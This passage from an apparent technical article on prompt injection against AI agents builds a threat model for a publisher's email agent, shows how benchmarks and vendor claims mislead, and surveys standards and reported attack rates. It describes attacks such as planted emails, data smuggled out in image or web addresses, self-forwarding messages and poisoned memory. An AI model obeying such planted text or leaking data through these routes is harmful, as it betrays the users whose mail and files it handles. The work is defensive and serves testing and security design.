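Such attacks can still do serious harm. The competitor might claim in the email that the printer is about to double its prices, and the agent might repeat this in its summary as a fact. If the publisher then cancels the contract, a person with full authority has taken the harmful action. CaMeL doesn't prevent this either, since the quarantined model may be fooled by the email and the user may read its answer. The tags could let the agent show which statements came from a stranger, but the publisher would still have to judge whether they were true.

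A check on tool calls can therefore support the claim that an injected model can't send a contract to anyone outside the company, but not the broader claim that it can't cause harm.

### Checks and tests that fail silently

Even a good policy can fail if the code that enforces it has a gap. An early version of ScopeGate refused any payment above the ceiling. One test input gave the amount as NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false, so the payment went through. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. The check also has to cover every way the agent can perform an action. For instance, an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to send mail without using the mail tool.

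Shaw audited a prompt injection benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The test program planted a text only if a description field exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the text, gave no warning and counted the run as an attack. If the other four attacks all succeed, a tester who counts the 39 as blocked reports an attack success rate of 9% for a system with no protection.

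The errors in this benchmark mostly made agents look less secure than they were. The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's task. When Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs by what the calls did, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a reported rate of 62.8%, but in the corrected test it read the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed it. These attacks were static, so Shaw doesn't claim that the model is safe.

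Another model failed all ten simple tasks that required a tool. It would have scored well for security because an agent that can't call tools can't leak a contract, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable.

Testers can catch most of these errors by first running the attacks without the defence to check that some succeed. They can also confirm from the logs that the agent read each planted text, and submit a few forbidden calls directly to the check. Shaw's test program won't start if it can't place an attack text where the agent will read it.

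## Writing the threat model and the claim

A written threat model records which calls are forbidden and who might try to cause them. Somebody has to decide both before a tester can submit a forbidden call.

### The email agent, field by field

Suppose the publisher's agent has five tools: search mail, read mail, search files, read files and send mail. It has no web access, keeps no memory between tasks and can't install skills. It can send mail without approval to the five people who work at the publishing house. If a message has any other recipient, ordinary code holds it back, shows the user the full text, attachments and addresses, and sends it only if the user approves.

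The program displays the agent's answers as plain text because an answer can leak data even if the agent doesn't use the mail tool. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks that exploit the display of images. The attacker plants text instructing the model to put an image in its answer and to write the stolen data into the image's web address. When the program tries to load the image, it sends that address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

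| Field | Assumption | Reason or evidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | All mail and files that the agent can read | Staff would forget to mark some of the secret ones | A harmful leak of something else, such as the user's contacts |
| Harm | Information from them reaches someone outside the company without the user's approval | Nobody can recall a sent message | The mail server's log shows an outside recipient but no matching approval |
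| Trusted parts | The user, the staff and their mailboxes, the mail server, the tools' code and the recipient check | Outsiders can't write to them, and the check is short enough to review | An unknown login, an unexplained change in the code, or a forbidden test call that goes through |
| The model | The attacker controls everything it writes | Adaptive attackers have broken most of the defences that rely on a model | None needed |
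| Inbox | Anyone can add messages but not change existing ones | The address is public, and only the mail server can edit stored mail | A message differs from its backup copy |
| Files | Staff and two outside partners can edit them | The sharing settings name these people | A new name in the settings |
| User's request | Only the user writes it | The user has to log in | A request in the log that the user doesn't recognise |
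| Knowledge | The attacker knows everything except passwords | Anyone can buy the same product and study it | A leaked password |
| Permitted changes | Any wording, sender name or attachment | The agent may read a message before the user does | None needed |
| Attempts and budget | No limit | New sender addresses cost nothing, and attackers can practise on their own copy | None needed |
| Exclusions | False answers, disruption, malicious tool updates and mistaken approvals | The recipient check can't prevent them | Complaints, or losses from one of these causes |

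Where the table lists "none needed", the assumption already gives the attacker everything, so it can't turn out to be too optimistic. The publisher has to watch the other assumptions. The weakest is probably its trust in staff mailboxes. An outsider could hijack one, or a colleague could set up automatic forwarding to a private account. Either way, whatever the agent sends to that mailbox leaves the company without approval. The publisher can check for this by regularly listing the forwarding rules on the mail server.

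The excluded harms are real and need other precautions. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that makes an agent do a slow task before answering, or tells it not to use its search tool. They also describe an email that instructs an agent to forward the email to all of the user's contacts. The recipient check would keep such an email inside the company, but the email could still spread among the five colleagues if they all use agents. The publisher might accept this risk because somebody would soon notice and could switch the agents off.

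Shaw includes a similar threat model for an agent that reads mail and files and queries a database. The attacker can put any text into that content but can't see the user's request. Shaw considers one attacker who knows the defence and one who doesn't, and excludes stored memory, malicious tool descriptions, images and systems with several agents. These exclusions clearly show what the results don't cover. However, the threat model has no field for the number of attempts, so readers can't tell from it how persistent an attacker the agent has to withstand.

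### Repairing "our agent blocks 99% of prompt injections"

Suppose that a vendor advertises the agent with this sentence because 99 of 100 attack texts from a public collection failed.

The result applies only to the 100 texts tested. Even for similar texts, one success in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%. The result also doesn't show that the vendor's defences blocked anything. In Shaw's corrected tests, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra without any defence resisted 42 of 43 attacks, or almost 98%. The vendor should also publish the result of the same test without its defences, and say which attacks the claim covers, such as any email that a stranger can send.

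The vendor also counted texts, while a buyer may take the figure to mean that 99% of attackers fail. The claim should therefore state how many attempts an attacker gets, say 20 emails to one user. Attackers can revise what they send, so the claim should also state how many versions they can test beforehand. Someone with their own account could easily try 1,000.

The claim should also name the version, the tools and the settings, because a customer who adds a tool or turns off a safeguard no longer has the system that the vendor tested. Finally, "blocks" could mean that a filter raised an alarm, that the model refused or that no information left the company, and the publisher cares only about the last of these.

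The repaired claim might read: "This claim applies to configuration 7 with all safeguards on. If a stranger practises 1,000 times on their own copy of the system and then sends one user up to 20 emails, the stranger will get information from the user's mail or files to an unapproved outside address at most 1% of the time."

A tester can now refute the claim, but the vendor is unlikely to be able to support it. To show that a rate above 1% is unlikely, the vendor would need about 300 independent attackers who all fail. If each attacker made 1,000 practice runs, the test would take about 300,000 runs, and the result would still cover only attackers no better than the testers. The limit of 20 emails is also doubtful, because the mail server can't link 50 sender addresses to one attacker.

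The vendor can drop these numbers by relying on the recipient check and not on the model:

"In configuration 7, nobody who can write to the user's inbox or shared files can make the agent pass information from the user's mail or files to anyone outside the company, unless the user approves the message."

This is a claim with a rate of zero for an attacker with unlimited attempts, and it holds only as long as the trusted parts in the table work. The check doesn't need to recognise a contract in disguise, because it holds back every message to an outsider. The vendor can support the claim by reviewing the code and submitting forbidden calls, including

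- a message with an outsider as a hidden recipient,
- a message to a group address that includes an outsider,
- an address that differs from a colleague's by one similar-looking character,
- a message whose attachment changes after the user has approved it.

A single forbidden call that goes through refutes the claim. Shaw's test program shows how to score such calls automatically. It defines the attacker's goal as a condition on the tool and its arguments, for example a call to the mail tool with a particular recipient.

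Because of the words "unless the user approves", the new claim remains true even when a user approves a leak by mistake. A user who writes 30 messages a day to people outside the company has to approve each one, and may soon stop reading them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) warns that confident, polished explanations from agents have misled people into approving harmful actions. (OWASP is a community that publishes lists of common weaknesses in software.) Suppose that the model follows 3% of planted emails and that the user wrongly approves one in ten of the resulting messages. Each planted email then has a 0.3% chance of causing a leak, and 100 independent ones have a 26% chance of causing at least one leak.

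The publisher should therefore measure how carefully people approve messages, for instance by occasionally submitting a test message with the wrong attachment. Letting messages to a few regular partners go out without approval would reduce the number of approval requests, but then those partners could receive any file.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Adding web browsing does the most damage to the claim because it gives the agent a new way to send data out. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make a model put private data in a web address on the attacker's server and then request that address. The recipient check doesn't cover such requests, so the full claim is false, although it is still true that no unapproved email leaves the company. Browsing also lets anyone with a web page write to the agent, but this alone changes little because the claim already assumes that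 the model is fooled. The publisher could restore the claim by allowing browsing only in separate tasks that have no access to mail or files.

Browsing would also undermine a claim that assumes a limit on the length of the attacker's text. A short email can direct the agent to a page with further instructions, so a limit of 10,000 characters per message would no longer limit how much of the attacker's text the model reads.

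If the attacker is an insider, the result depends on what the insider can write. An employee could plant text that makes the owner's agent send the salary list to that employee, and the check would allow it because the employee is on the staff list. The agent still can't send the list directly to an outsider, but the employee can forward it. The publisher would need reader tags like CaMeL's to protect files from colleagues. An employee who can edit the recipient check itself is inside the trust boundary, and none of the claim holds against that person.

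Attackers have already poisoned Gemini's stored memory, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. If the agent gets a stored memory, the final claim still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often or how long the model is fooled. The earlier claim about 20 emails no longer holds, because its tests started each task with an empty memory. The final claim would fail if the agent kept the staff list in its memory, where planted text could add a name, or if customers of the same product shared a memory.

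Publishing the model's weights would not affect the final claim, because its attacker already controls whatever the model writes. The claim with a 1% rate would need new tests. Its attacker had only 1,000 practice runs on the product, while someone with the weights can practise without limit and without the vendor noticing.

### When to revise a threat model

The publisher should revise the threat model whenever the agent gets a new tool, someone new can write to one of its sources, a sign in the table's last column appears, or someone publishes an attack on something the threat model lists as trusted or excluded. A change to an existing tool can matter just as much as a new one. For example, if the mail tool gains a function for sharing files by link, the check has to cover links too.

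Updating the model doesn't affect the final claim, but any success rate measured on the old model describes only that model. It makes sense to rerun the forbidden calls after every update and to schedule a full review, because people forget to report small changes.

### The same form for the detector and the recommender

Bitton and colleagues provide ready-made entries for threat models of this kind. They list 15 components to protect, including some a vendor might overlook, such as the process that labels training data and the store of old models. Their levels of attacker knowledge range from knowing the whole system to knowing only the learning algorithm or the raw data. A phisher who sees only whether a warning appears has what they call "decision-based query access".

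The numbers in the table are invented.

| Field | Phishing detector | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The browser opens a phishing page without a warning | A product's share of customers' rows rises by more than half a percentage point |
| Trusted parts | The vendor's servers, the weights and the staff who label pages | The shop's servers and existing customers' accounts |
| Who can write | Phishers write their pages, and anyone can report a page | Any account can add clicks, ratings and purchases, and sellers write descriptions |
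| Knowledge | The features but not the weights | The algorithm and all public ratings, but not other customers' clicks |
| Permitted changes | Any page that customers take for the bank's and that delivers their passwords | Any activity by the attacker's own accounts |
| Attempts and budget | 100 page loads, 20 false reports and 50 dollars per page | 500 new accounts, 5,000 dollars and eight weekly retrainings |
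| Exclusions | Honest sites that a phisher has broken into | Hijacked accounts and real customers whom a seller pays |
| Sign of failure | Leaked weights, a burst of reports, or many loads of slightly different pages | New accounts that keep choosing the same products, or logins from unknown devices |

For the detector, the claim could be that this week's model misses any given page of this kind at most 2% of the time. For the recommender, it could be that no such attacker causes the harm in the table.

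Both claims need their limits on attempts and money, unlike the email agent's claim, where those limits could be dropped. The email agent can do the harm only through a tool call, which ordinary code can refuse, whereas a missing warning or a bad recommendation is the model's own output. The operators therefore have to enforce the limits or at least monitor them. A vendor that runs the detector on its own servers can count page loads, but one that ships the model inside the browser can't.

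### What standards and the law ask for

Public standards supply headings for a threat model but mostly leave the numbers to whoever writes it. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides the headings of goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its guidance is voluntary, and it deliberately doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. It therefore has no equivalent of the 1% or the 20 emails. According to the taxonomy, results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

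In January 2026, the US agency NIST asked for public comment on the security of AI agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the agent. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) acknowledges that not every threat applies to every agent and asks how to assess the security of a particular one. It also asks what documentation from a model's developer would help companies that build on the model. Responses were due by 9 March, and the notice imposes no requirements.

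The notice also covers models that pursue the wrong objective without anyone having tampered with them. A form that begins with the attacker's identity has no place for this risk, although the publisher's recipient check covers most such cases. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST began a programme in February to develop technical standards for agents, including for their identity and security.

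OWASP's list names ten risks, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a real incident for six of them. According to Fidelis Security, each entry contains a description, common weaknesses, examples of attacks and countermeasures. An earlier OWASP guide provides a reference threat model and worked examples. The publisher can use the list to look for gaps. The final claim covers hijacked goals, misuse of the mail tool and agents that go wrong by themselves, but only where these would leak information. The threat model excludes supply-chain attacks and misplaced human trust. Poisoned memory, unexpected code execution and forged messages between agents would arise in configuration 7 only if the publisher added the relevant features. The publisher still has to decide how many attempts to allow for and what rate of harm is acceptable.

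ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is useful for the same purpose. It describes techniques that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated, and readers pick out the ones that apply to them.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, although its duties don't apply yet. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The publisher's agent probably isn't one of these. A high-risk system will have to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. It requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but doesn't specify how much knowledge to assume the attacker has, how many attempts to allow for or what success rate is too high. The phrase "unauthorised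 third parties" seems to exclude employees who misuse legitimate access.

### What two laboratories publish

A company that builds on another developer's model can read the model's system card, a report on its testing that the developer publishes at release. The table of contents of one Anthropic card lists a tool-use benchmark separately from tests with adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browsing. This helps because results differ greatly between these settings.

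The table gives figures for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published the browser results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported on the cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from TechFeed. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A question mark means the answer can't be determined from the reported figure.

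| Model | What the attacker writes | Adaptive | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | content in a browser | yes | 100 per environment, counted singly | off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | content in a browser | yes | 100 per environment, counted singly | on | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | content in a graphical interface | ? | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | content in a graphical interface | ? | 200 | off | 78.6% |
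| Opus 4.6 | content in a graphical interface | ? | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | content in a coding environment | yes | 1 | off | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | content in a coding environment | yes | 1 | on | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 | web pages | ? | ? | ? | 0% of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | content in 28 scenarios of several kinds | probably not (1,130 collected attacks) | 15 | ? | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | content that tools return | ? | counted singly | ? | 3.77% |
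| GPT-5.6 Sol | the user's own prompt | ? | counted singly | ? | 0.05% |

A success rate per attempt doesn't determine the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. Similarly, given the 3.77% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker who makes 20 attempts without learning from them could succeed anywhere between 3.77% and 54% of the time. TechRepublic rightly warns that these percentages are not the probability of a breach in practice.

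The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 also doesn't show how many environments the attacker broke. Each percentage in Anthropic's chart is an average over about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, or 22 to 32 environments at 100 attempts each. Between 31 and 45 of the attempts would have succeeded, and those successes could all have come from one environment or been spread across all of them. A publisher whose agent does a single job would want to know how the successes were distributed.

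Comparisons between versions can also mislead. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time. Readers can't tell from those two figures alone whether the model became easier to fool, the attackers got better or the environments changed. Anthropic has since replaced its earlier benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to TechFeed, so results from before and after that change aren't comparable either.

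Some of the samples may be very small. The 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, with the safeguards making a difference in only three. Even the 0% for Opus 5 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

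OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. As a security claim, this has the same gaps as the vendor's 99%, and it concerns attacks by users, not planted emails. The difference matters because, in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, content from tools was about 75 times as likely to mislead the model as a direct attack by the user was, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

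Results measured with safeguards on apply only to products that run those safeguards. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software. The publisher's agent may not have the same safeguards if it calls the model from another company's program.

Developers could fix most of this by publishing one line per scenario that lists the agent's tools, what the attacker could write, the safeguards in use and the number of attempts before the first success. The publisher could then leave out the scenarios that involve tools its agent lacks and work out the rate for 20 attempts. Publishing these details would also help answer NIST's question about documentation. NIST also asks which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities, and developers could address that concern by keeping the attack texts private.
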